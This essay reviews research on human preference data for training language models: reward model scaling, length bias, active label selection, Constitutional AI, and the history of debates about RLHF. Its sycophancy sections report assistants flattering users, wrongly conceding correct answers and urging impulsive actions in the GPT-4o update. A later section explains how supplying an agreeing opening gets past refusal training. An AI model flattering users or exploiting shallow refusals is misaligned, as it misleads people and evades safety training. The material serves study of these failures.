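Another comparison in the same paper gives a similar result. The team trained 72-billion-parameter reward models on three public data sets, without the forum votes. Going from about 7,000 comparisons to about 800,000, roughly a hundredfold increase, raised accuracy on mathematics from 70% to 79%. Accuracy in predicting the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, rose only from 65% to 68%. The data sets differ in more than size, so this is a rough guide to the effect of adding more data.

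Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, got better results with human preferences. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million of these unchecked gave no improvement over the small set they had started with. People then checked some of the labels, and language models checked many more, using the human-checked ones as examples. Reward models trained on the checked data improved steadily. About 290,000 checked comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final version, trained on 26 million comparisons, predicted the Chatbot Arena choices 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the best earlier open models.

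So more data can help with predicting human choices, once the bad labels are removed. When Liu and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the labels they had thrown out and added them back, the reward model improved further, so those labels had often been worse than random.

Preference labels were much more useful when raters could verify the answers. In a small experiment, labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. Labels from the same number of raters who also had guidelines written for each question, a search engine and a way to run code raised it by 3.2 points. Many of the tests behind that score measure accuracy on facts and code, where looking things up helps most.

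### Biases that more labels don't remove

Random mistakes average out over many labels. Shared tastes don't. Suppose that raters respond to the quality of an answer, $q$, but also have a slight weakness for length, $\ell$, so that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,\ell(y).$$

A reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from these people will learn $r$ exactly, including the $b\,\ell$ term, so extra labels only give a more precise estimate of the wrong target.

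Optimization then enlarges the bias. If two answers are equally good but one earns an extra 0.1 of reward for its length, people would choose the longer one 52.5% of the time. That preference is so weak that detecting it reliably would take well over a thousand comparisons. But the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of producing the longer answer by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, that is a factor of 148. Real training stops long before this optimum, so the actual effect is smaller but in the same direction.

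More preference data corrects only one of the two sources of length bias. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed that their reward model favored long summaries more than people did. The *WorldPM* experiments show why a reward model would exaggerate people's preference for length. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one, because it had first learned the easy rule that longer is better. With more data, accuracy rose steadily on the pairs in which voters had preferred the shorter answer and held on the others, so the exaggeration shrank. But the voters themselves tended to prefer longer answers, and collecting more of their votes would not have changed that.

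Careful instructions to raters can reduce the bias in their labels. When Wang and colleagues corrected their tests for length and formatting, the results changed considerably for Chatbot Arena's visitors and for GPT-4, but barely for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 labels came from trained raters who followed written guidelines, and the labels had to agree with each other.

### Sycophancy

Raters may also like answers that agree with them, which would train models towards sycophancy, or seeking a user's approval at the expense of being right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly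 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. If a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

To see whether human feedback was to blame, the team took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model predicted people's choices from these descriptions with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

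As expected, training against such comparisons had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues optimized answers harder against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They got more truthful answers by giving the same reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could evidently distinguish truth from flattery to some extent, but the comparisons hadn't trained it to prioritize truth.

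This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that human labels cause sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most of the earlier work is observational and can't separate a biased reward from the effects of the training algorithm. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much each answer agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons, and found that the preference for agreement was weaker than commonly believed.

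| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right and the assistant should agree. The collections differed most when users made moral or personal claims that were wrong. Chatbot Arena's visitors favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

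*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because asking which answer is better always mixes quality with agreement. This is true of more data of the same kind, but the Community Alignment figures suggest that changing who the raters are and what they judge could help. Still, a small average preference for agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because optimization can greatly enlarge it.

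Users may not notice the problem either. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people in one experiment trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Raters who react this way may not correct the bias in the next round of labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This went wrong in public on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o, then its main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier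 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. In its earlier statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

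OpenAI's tests before the release missed the same problem as the training. The model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good.

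The company doesn't give the number of clicks and says only that they likely played a role. But with that many users, a shortage of human feedback can hardly have been the problem. The clicks measured whether people liked an answer at that moment, and a larger sample would have measured the same thing more precisely.

### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Preference data can also fail by leaving situations out. For example, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons contained few thoughtful answers to harmful requests. A less obvious gap is what happens in the middle of an answer.

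Qi and colleagues reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. The trained model learns to open with something like "I can't help with that", and even a base model will usually continue such an opening with a refusal. But if the answer begins with agreement, the trained model continues much as the base model would have. People can therefore get around the training by supplying an agreeing opening themselves.

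*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for both imitation of written answers and direct training on comparisons. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. Once a refusal has begun, the base model's predictions for the rest of it are already nearly right, so there is little to correct. Repeating the training steps doesn't help, because each step barely changes the predictions for later tokens.

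A small set of labels can train a model to refuse because the base model can already continue a refusal. For the same reason, the labels leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. More comparisons between answers that refuse from the start and answers that comply from the start probably wouldn't help much, because they differ in their opening words and training can fit every label by changing only those words.

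Later work has mostly confirmed the finding but made the problem look less permanent. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found more traces of the base model's habits in answers to harmful prompts than in answers to harmless ones. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) showed that models still carry information about harm while writing a harmful answer. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of such an answer, the model's internal state at that point clearly reflected the harm, and more strongly the longer the answer had run. Training had failed to connect this internal signal to what the model wrote next.

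Changes in the training method have extended the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged version of training on comparisons against the ordinary version. Between the 20th and the 100th token of an unsafe answer, the staged version lowered the probability of the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly, and the models resisted supplied openings better. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering, using rewards that a program can check. Their output differed from the base model's throughout the answer on safety prompts but hardly changed on ordinary prompts.

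## Getting more from each human label

In most of the projects described so far, the model wrote two or more answers and a person compared them, whether or not the comparison would improve the reward model. Some of those comparisons must have been a waste of money, because the reward model could already predict many of the choices, and others concerned answers that the policy would soon stop giving. Researchers have since tried to select more useful comparisons, and some have replaced most of the raters with written rules.

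### Choosing questions during training

Earlier attempts to choose the comparisons had reported savings of two to five times. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report more than tenfold. The work comes from Google DeepMind and used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. The program works through as many as 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. For each batch:

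1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. From the 120 possible pairs of those answers, the program picks the pair on which the reward model is least certain and requests a choice.
3. The reward model adjusts its parameters slightly to fit the 64 new choices.
4. The policy adjusts to favour the answers that the updated reward model scores higher. This step uses the labelled pairs, the best- and worst-scoring of the 16 answers, and then answers to 64 more prompts, which need no labels.

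At 64 labels a round, 20,000 labels take about 310 rounds. Anthropic's weekly schedule in 2022 allowed about five. Retraining both models from scratch each round, as Anthropic did, would take far too much compute with this many rounds, so each round continues training from the previous round's weights.

The policy's training rule has an unusual term in it. If the reward model gives an answer a probability $p$ of beating its rival, the strength of the push towards that answer is

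$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon.$$

Without $\epsilon$, an answer with a 70% chance of winning would get a push of 0.2 and its rival a push of −0.2. The small positive number $\epsilon$, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, is added to both. If it were 0.02, the pushes would be 0.22 and −0.18. A KL penalty also keeps the policy near a running average of its recent versions instead of the frozen starting model, so the policy can move far from where it started if it moves slowly.

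Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping before the collapse or training more slowly gave worse results than adding the nudge. The paper doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that making a bad answer less probable doesn't determine where the probability goes, and some of it may go to gibberish. The policy picks each token from its five most likely candidates, so a small reward for whatever it writes takes probability away from the thousands of unlikely ones. Choshen and colleagues had suspected that a constant reward did something similar in translation. Here the nudge seems to keep the model coherent while it learns from the real reward.

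The team also tried training the policy directly on the choices, with no reward model, and couldn't make that competitive.

### A reward model that measures its own uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score and doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it. The DeepMind version has a main scorer and 100 small extra ones, which together add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each extra scorer is the sum of two networks, one with fixed random parameters and one that learns from the labels. At first, the random networks make the 100 scorers disagree about everything. As labels arrive, the trained networks learn to cancel the random differences, but only for the kinds of answer that the labels cover, so any remaining disagreement shows where the labels provide little evidence.

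For each pair of answers, every extra scorer predicts the probability that the first answer will win. The program then requests a human label for the pair on which these predictions vary most.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Paying a person to choose between the first two would be a waste, but selecting pairs at random will sometimes lead to this.

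Choosing questions by how much the reward models disagreed didn't reliably help the agents of 2017, whose three small reward models were trained only on human labels. The scorers here are built on a language model that already distinguishes differences in meaning from differences in wording, which may be why their disagreements are more useful.

### The measured gain

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method did as well as offline RLHF did with 200,000. All the labels came from a simulator rather than from people. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. For each pair of responses, it scored both, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and chose between them at random using that probability. The same simulator then judged the results on 1,000 new prompts.

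Asghari and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to hold for people because the simulator's preferences are more complex than a 9-billion-parameter model could represent. This is reasonable, but the simulator has a single, stable set of preferences, and its randomness follows exactly the formula that the learning method assumes. The 2012 experiment with a simulated expert had the same weakness. Real raters disagree with one another and get tired, and they may find the pairs that the program prioritizes unusually hard to judge.

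The comparison also uses the weakest baseline, since both Anthropic and Meta had stopped collecting labels purely offline by 2023. The team tested a version that retrains after every 25,600 labels, which is closer to what those companies did, and it also beat offline RLHF. A company that already collects labels in rounds should therefore expect less than a tenfold gain.

### The extrapolated gain

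The paper's more striking number is a thousandfold gain: a million labels collected its way would match a billion collected offline. Nobody has measured this. The team fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting model,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants chosen to fit the results. It then extended both curves. The constant $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink as labels accumulate. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the gain grows as

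$$n^{\,b_{\text{new}}/b_{\text{offline}}\,-\,1}.$$

Between 20,000 labels and a million, $n$ rises 50-fold, while the gain rises about 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. That requires the new method's $b$ to be about 2.2 times the offline method's. If the true ratio were 1.6, the gain at a million labels would be about 100, and if the two values were equal, it would still be 10. The thousandfold figure depends heavily on this ratio, which the team estimated from runs of at most 200,000 labels. It also requires the offline curve to stay accurate up to 5,000 times that many labels.

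The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100%, but on some prompts no answer can beat the starting model's. If the starting model already gives the right word for the comment about drinking water, a perfect model can only tie, which counts as 50%. If one prompt in ten were like that, the win rate could never exceed 95%, and both curves would have to flatten out.

It's hard to say which way this would move the estimate. If offline RLHF levels off early, as the work on overoptimization suggests it might, no number of offline labels would match the new method, and the gain would be infinite. If the new method levels off first, most of its million labels would add nothing. A direct test isn't feasible, since a billion human comparisons at two minutes each would take 33 million hours. But somebody could run the new method with a million simulated labels and see whether it keeps improving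 as predicted.

### Letting the model answer the easy questions

A program can also reduce the number of labels needed by supplying some itself. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly on a ready-made set of about 62,000 comparisons. If the model's own scores gave one answer at least an 82% chance of winning, the program recorded that answer as the winner. Otherwise, it looked up the label. This method used about 32,000 labels, and the resulting model averaged 59.0 on six standard tests, compared with 58.7 for ordinary training on the full set.

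The method used half as many labels and produced a slightly better model, but the labels it saved had added almost nothing to ordinary training, which had already reached 58.6 after 35,700 labels. The advantage also came from a single test, of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaged over the other five tests, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. When Ji and colleagues skipped the easy pairs instead of letting the model label them, the average fell to about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Asking people only about uncertain pairs therefore didn't help by itself, and the benefit came from training on the model's own confident guesses.

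Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, make a better case for choosing questions. Their policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of a group of reward models votes for its favourite. If $p_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$, their measure of disagreement is the entropy

$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.69 for an even split between two answers. The program then divides each batch of prompts into a high-disagreement group and a low-disagreement group, and requests labels only for the first. For the other prompts, it picks the pair of answers on which the reward models are most confident and uses their average prediction as the label. These home-made labels train the policy but never the reward models, which would otherwise be confirming their own mistakes.

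The table lists the number of labels each method requested and its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers and the scores are corrected for answer length.

| Policy | Label for every prompt | SEA, an earlier selective method | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 12.9% (64,000 labels) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama, 1 billion | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
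| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used about half as many labels as it would take to label every prompt, and about a third fewer than the earlier method. On the Llama models, its scores are too close to SEA's to tell which is better, so its advantage there is that it used fewer labels. A version that sent the same proportion of prompts for labelling but picked them at random did worse in all three paired runs, so the choice of prompts mattered.

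A reward model also supplied the labels in this experiment, and its labels were always consistent, which Singhal and colleagues list as a limitation. None of these three projects collected labels from people during training, so the number of human labels the methods would save is still a guess.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a risk in all online collection, which is that a policy may stop writing some kind of answer after a few unlucky comparisons, and then no later label can correct the mistake. The method tracks which kinds of comparison people have already made and adds a bonus for unfamiliar ones. Zhu and colleagues had recommended the reverse, lowering the score of anything the labels barely cover. Both approaches can be right, because an unfamiliar answer is risky when no more labels are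 coming but worth trying when the next batch can show whether it was good.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, cut computation to a third by predicting which questions are worth training on before the model answers them. All the judgments come from a reward model, so the method saves no human work, and "data-efficient" in the title doesn't refer to human data.

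### Judgments that people have already made

Websites hold millions of judgments that people made for their own reasons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used these judgments to add a stage of training between ordinary pretraining and training on comparisons that a developer pays for. In this stage, they trained reward models on votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed as vandalism. They then trained the models on small sets of comparisons for seven tasks, such as picking the better summary or the more sensible end to a story.

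With only 500 comparisons per task, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000, it still helped the large models, but less. The free judgments therefore mainly substitute for the first few thousand paid ones.

Training worked best when it discarded part of the ranking information. The reward model learned to tell whether a text carried the right tag, "good" or "bad", rather than which of two texts ranked higher. This raised accuracy on the final tasks by about 5% with 500 comparisons and 2% with 5,000. Askell and colleagues were surprised, but think that a model trained on a forum's detailed ranking has to unlearn it when the paid raters want something else. This fits the later finding that 15 million forum votes made reward models no better at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

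### Half an hour for one bit

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who invented PPO, complained about the opposite kind of waste on the podcast TalkRL. His team had built WebGPT, a model that searches the web and answers questions with citations. Raters compared two answers, checked the sources and scored qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy. Training used only one bit from all this work, which Schulman said "might've taken like half an hour". Using the other scores had given little improvement. He thought it should be possible to do better, but said this method, which "seems kind of dumb", was hard to beat.

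At that rate, a full-time rater produces at most 4,000 bits a year, or half a kilobyte. But spending half an hour on each comparison also makes each choice more reliable. Suppose a hurried rater picks the better of two answers on an unfamiliar subject 60% of the time, and a rater who checks the citations picks it 90% of the time. One careful choice then carries about as much information as 18 hurried ones.

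In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) paid for more careful labels on an NVIDIA data set of only 10,681 pairs of answers. At least three people rated every answer, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best, dropped pairs on which people still disagreed, and discarded about half of all the ratings it had paid for. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Some of that rise came automatically from removing disagreement, but clearer instructions and the removal of unreliable raters also contributed.

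The team trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of pairs of responses. The one trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, while the one trained on Anthropic's much larger set of comparisons from 2022 scored 73.9%.

HelpSteer2 has about a fifteenth as many pairs as Anthropic's set, but the difference in human effort is far smaller. Each HelpSteer2 pair kept three ratings, and about as many were discarded, so annotators read a pair of answers roughly 64,000 times and filled in ten scores each time. Anthropic's workers made 162,000 single choices.

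Careful rating was only one of the changes in HelpSteer2. Its answers came mostly from newer, stronger models, and most of its prompts came from real ChatGPT users. Stiennon and colleagues had mostly preferred labeling more pairs to labeling the same pairs repeatedly, and Schulman said on the podcast that a large noisy data set can be as good as a small clean one. He worried more about consistent biases.

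HelpSteer2 also got some use out of the extra scores that had disappointed Schulman. People scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and the reward model learned to predict all five. Five scores can carry up to 11.6 bits of information, but in practice they overlap a lot (correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94). Wang and colleagues think a separate score for verbosity helped keep the model from scoring answers higher just for being long. Their comparison with the older data sets doesn't prove this, because it changes too many things at once.

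Schulman also thought written critiques were promising. Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, had people write what was good and bad about 1,000 answers and then correct the answers. A 40-billion-parameter model trained on these critiques and corrections then revised ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4 preferred the revised version 56.6% of the time after one round and 65.9% after five, counting ties as half.

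The critiques contributed less than this suggests. Human judges preferred a model trained to draft, criticize and revise over one trained only on the finished answers by 64% to 36%, but over one trained to draft and revise without criticizing by only 54% to 46%. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on flawed answers paired with their corrections. Each record also took a rater much longer than a click, and a second person checked it. Jin and colleagues show that 1,000 records can be enough for this task, but they don't show that an hour of writing critiques improves a model more than an hour of comparing answers.

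### Ten principles in place of 44,000 labels

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced all human labels for harmful behaviour with about ten written principles. The method started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful.

In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, for instance by recommending an app to someone who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The program then prompts the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and the model points out that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. Next, the program prompts it to rewrite the answer without those faults. The critique and rewrite can be repeated several times, with a principle drawn at random each time. Supervised fine-tuning on the final versions gives a model that mostly avoids harmful answers.

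The second stage is RLHF with AI feedback in place of some human comparisons. The new model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a language model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. Its choices are the AI feedback. The team combined them with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowd workers found the new model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness labels. It also explained its objections, whereas the earlier assistant had often just evaded the question. The test somewhat favoured the new model, because the workers who compared the models had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the workers who supplied the older labels had rewarded evasion.

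This saves many human labels, since Anthropic's earlier assistant had needed 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Researchers can also now change what counts as harmful by editing a sentence and running the program again, instead of collecting new comparisons. This partly answers Christiano's complaint, from before 2017, that researchers can't reuse judgments of a system's own behaviour.

Most of the human judgment remains, but in other places. Researchers wrote the principles and revised them in what they call a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", which must have meant looking at the results and deciding what they disliked. They still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful. The judge model could learn what "unethical" means only because people wrote about ethics in its pretraining text.

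The principles and the labels contain roughly similar amounts of information. At about 0.2 bit each, 44,000 comparisons carry roughly 1.1 kilobytes. The instructions in the wifi example take up about 265 characters, so ten such sets would take up 2.6 kilobytes, or much less after compression. Principles and labels both work because the model already has the concepts, but a sentence picks out a concept with far less effort than thousands of noisy clicks do. Bai and colleagues remark that with so few bits involved, "it's worth studying these bits carefully".

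Constitutional AI saves a great deal of labelling, but it gives more influence to the few human judgments that remain. People can read ten sentences of principles and say what they add up to, which nobody can do with 44,000 comparisons. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) treats this readable document as one of the main differences from RLHF. But the values in it come from a few employees instead of a large group of workers, and the document leaves open how to apply them. A judge model interprets the principles thousands of times without anyone checking. If it consistently misreads one, more AI feedback will only repeat the error.

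### What laboratories buy now

Nobody outside the companies knows how much human judgment goes into the latest models. Lambert wrote in 2026 that the balance between human and AI preference data in them is unknown, and that no open model has been released with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Meta reported how many comparisons it collected for Llama 2, but for Llama 3, Wang and colleagues note, it gave only a combined figure of 10 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

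Developers now get judgments from at least three sources. Professional workforces still produce comparisons for the most popular models. AI feedback supplies a growing share, and many new or small teams use it, or somebody else's reward model, to avoid buying any human data. The third source is programs that check answers. In mathematics, a correct solution can be ranked above an incorrect one. A program can also build pairs for instruction-following. For example, it can prompt a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", prompt it again without that condition, and record the first poem as the better response to the full request.

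These checks don't need a person to rate each answer, but someone has to supply the problems. Lambert writes that, apart from comparisons, human data work now goes mainly into writing prompts and into difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do.

Collecting preference data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and Lambert thinks teams probably spend millions on data that never reaches a final model. Much of the waste comes from rater training and scheduling rather than from algorithms. Teams throw out more of the early batches than of later ones because raters are still learning what the buyer wants. Suppliers book their mathematics and programming experts weeks ahead, so a team that isn't ready can't easily postpone. By the time it is ready to use the labels, they may describe answers that its model no longer gives.

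DeepMind's method would fit badly into a contract under which suppliers deliver labels in weekly batches. The method needs about 310 batches to reach 20,000 labels, which would take six years. With 64 raters on call, each answering within two minutes, the same labels would take a little over ten hours.

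## Which early intuitions failed, and which held

In 2016, labelling everything that one Atari agent did would have taken about 1,000 hours. A year later, the agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* needed at most five hours of human feedback. The earlier calculation was correct, but an agent could learn without a person judging everything it did.

The early doubt that people could provide enough feedback was reasonable but wrong. Published work had already described a way around the problem, which was to train a model to predict human judgments. TAMER had learned to predict its trainer's approval in 2009, and Christiano's essay on Arbital proposed training an evaluator to stand in for the person. But nobody knew whether a deep network could learn from so few labels, and Christiano himself wrote that existing techniques probably weren't good enough yet for the uses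 he had in mind.

The intuition that human feedback takes too much time may still be right about harder tasks. A reward model reduces the number of judgments needed, but not the time each one takes. At 4 seconds each, 5,500 comparisons of Atari clips take about 6 hours. At the half hour that Schulman mentioned for a researched answer, the same number would take 2,750 hours, well over the total that once looked prohibitive. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano explains that the more elaborate methods he wanted to try also learn from expensive feedback, so he first needed to show that the simple version was affordable.

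### Networks that started from nothing

On TalkRL, Schulman said that pretrained models generalize well, which is surprising to people who remember the days "when everything was trained from scratch and very fragile". The argument that human feedback carries too few bits assumes training from scratch. If a network starts from random numbers, it has to learn everything about a task from its training signal, and a few thousand clicks can't teach it English. If it has already learned from much of the web, the clicks only have to narrow down what it does. Schulman describes a pretrained model as roughly an ensemble of all the people who wrote on the internet. Feedback then makes it act like the best of them, or like a safe and slightly corporate one, depending on what the raters are told to reward.

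LeCun was therefore right about what rewards can't do, and his cake analogy fairly describes how developers now build language models. But it was wrong to infer that a signal with so little information couldn't change behaviour much.

For language, that inference was probably correct in 2016. Christiano's 2017 prototype used a weak language model and did not succeed, though it isn't certain that the weak model was the reason. Schulman gives a second case, an early OpenAI project called World of Bits, in which agents tried to carry out tasks in a web browser by looking at the pixels on the screen. It was "way too early", and OpenAI abandoned the idea for a few years. The idea became feasible, as WebGPT, when language models could read the text of a page.

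The robots and Atari agents also had no pretraining, but they succeeded because their goals were simple. Starting from scratch only limited how complicated a goal a few thousand labels could teach.

The translation researchers' version of the doubt has held up better. Choshen and colleagues thought reinforcement learning would help only where a model was already nearly right. Most later successes fit that description, because pretraining had made good answers likely enough to appear among the policy's samples.

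### Noise

A reward model can learn from careless raters because it fits one scoring rule to all the labels at once. Anthropic's reward model learned a useful rule even though its labels were probably right only three times in four. People who worried about careless raters assumed that each label had to be trustworthy on its own, so they thought each question needed several raters.

Schulman thinks nothing can be learned above some level of noise, but he worries more about consistent biases. He also points out that training pushes a policy toward the reward model's errors. He calls the resulting answers "targeted" examples and considers them worse than merely unfamiliar text.

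The early skeptics were right that human judgments contain errors that matter, but they mostly worried about the wrong ones. Knox and Stone came closer in 2009 when they worried that a trainer's standards would drift, because drift is a systematic error.

### What the optimists got wrong

Plenty of people expected human feedback to be useful, so the record doesn't quite support a story of skeptics being refuted. The 2017 paper lists a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and rankings, going back to 2011, and Christiano's first post on the subject dates from 2015. He said most researchers thought the method impractical, but he was describing the people he talked to, who weren't a random sample.

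Christiano was less confident than the outcome might suggest. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using synthetic feedback instead of paid human labelers to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of labels. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Christiano describes the result as "surprisingly successful".

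His forecasts then became too optimistic. The language-model project ran late, and so did an early version of amplification, in which people judge difficult work with the help of AI systems. He had planned that version for around the end of 2018, and he says both timelines were off by a factor of about 2.5.

Christiano made a larger error about debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and decomposition, which splits a hard question into easier ones. He had expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but says in the discussion under his essay that he was off by about two orders of magnitude. He adds that most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later.

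The optimists' remedies had mixed success too. Besides the learned evaluator, the Arbital essay recommended active learning, or asking people about the most informative cases. The learned evaluator worked almost at once. Active learning that chose questions by disagreement gave no reliable benefit in 2017, and the large savings reported in 2026 came from experiments with simulated raters.

Both camps misjudged how much depended on the starting model. The skeptics didn't expect the network to have already learned most of what it needed, and Christiano expected too much of the networks available to him. He also recalls discussing at the time that later models might need no new labels because they could predict people's judgments. He wrote this down in 2023, after Anthropic had published Constitutional AI, so it is weaker evidence that he anticipated AI feedback than a record from the time would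 be.

### The argument over who doubted what about values

The 2016 objection about values assumed a learner with no concept of safety or enjoyment, which was true of learners at the time. By 2023, GPT-4 could discuss both at length, and people began to argue about who should change their minds.

Matthew Barnett thought that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he separates three things:

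- An AI understands human values if its model of the world includes them, even if nobody can get the knowledge out.
- Developers have specified human values if they possess a function that says how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would.
- An AI cares about human values if it acts to promote them.

Barnett's argument is about the second. He agrees that MIRI never doubted the first, and he doesn't claim that anyone has achieved the third. But people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer, so something close to the function that the second requires exists, though MIRI had said it would be hard to get. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he called the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it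 to fill a cauldron, a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail that way.

In the best-known text in the dispute, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works at MIRI, imagines a machine that brings about any outcome its user can specify. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window instead. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

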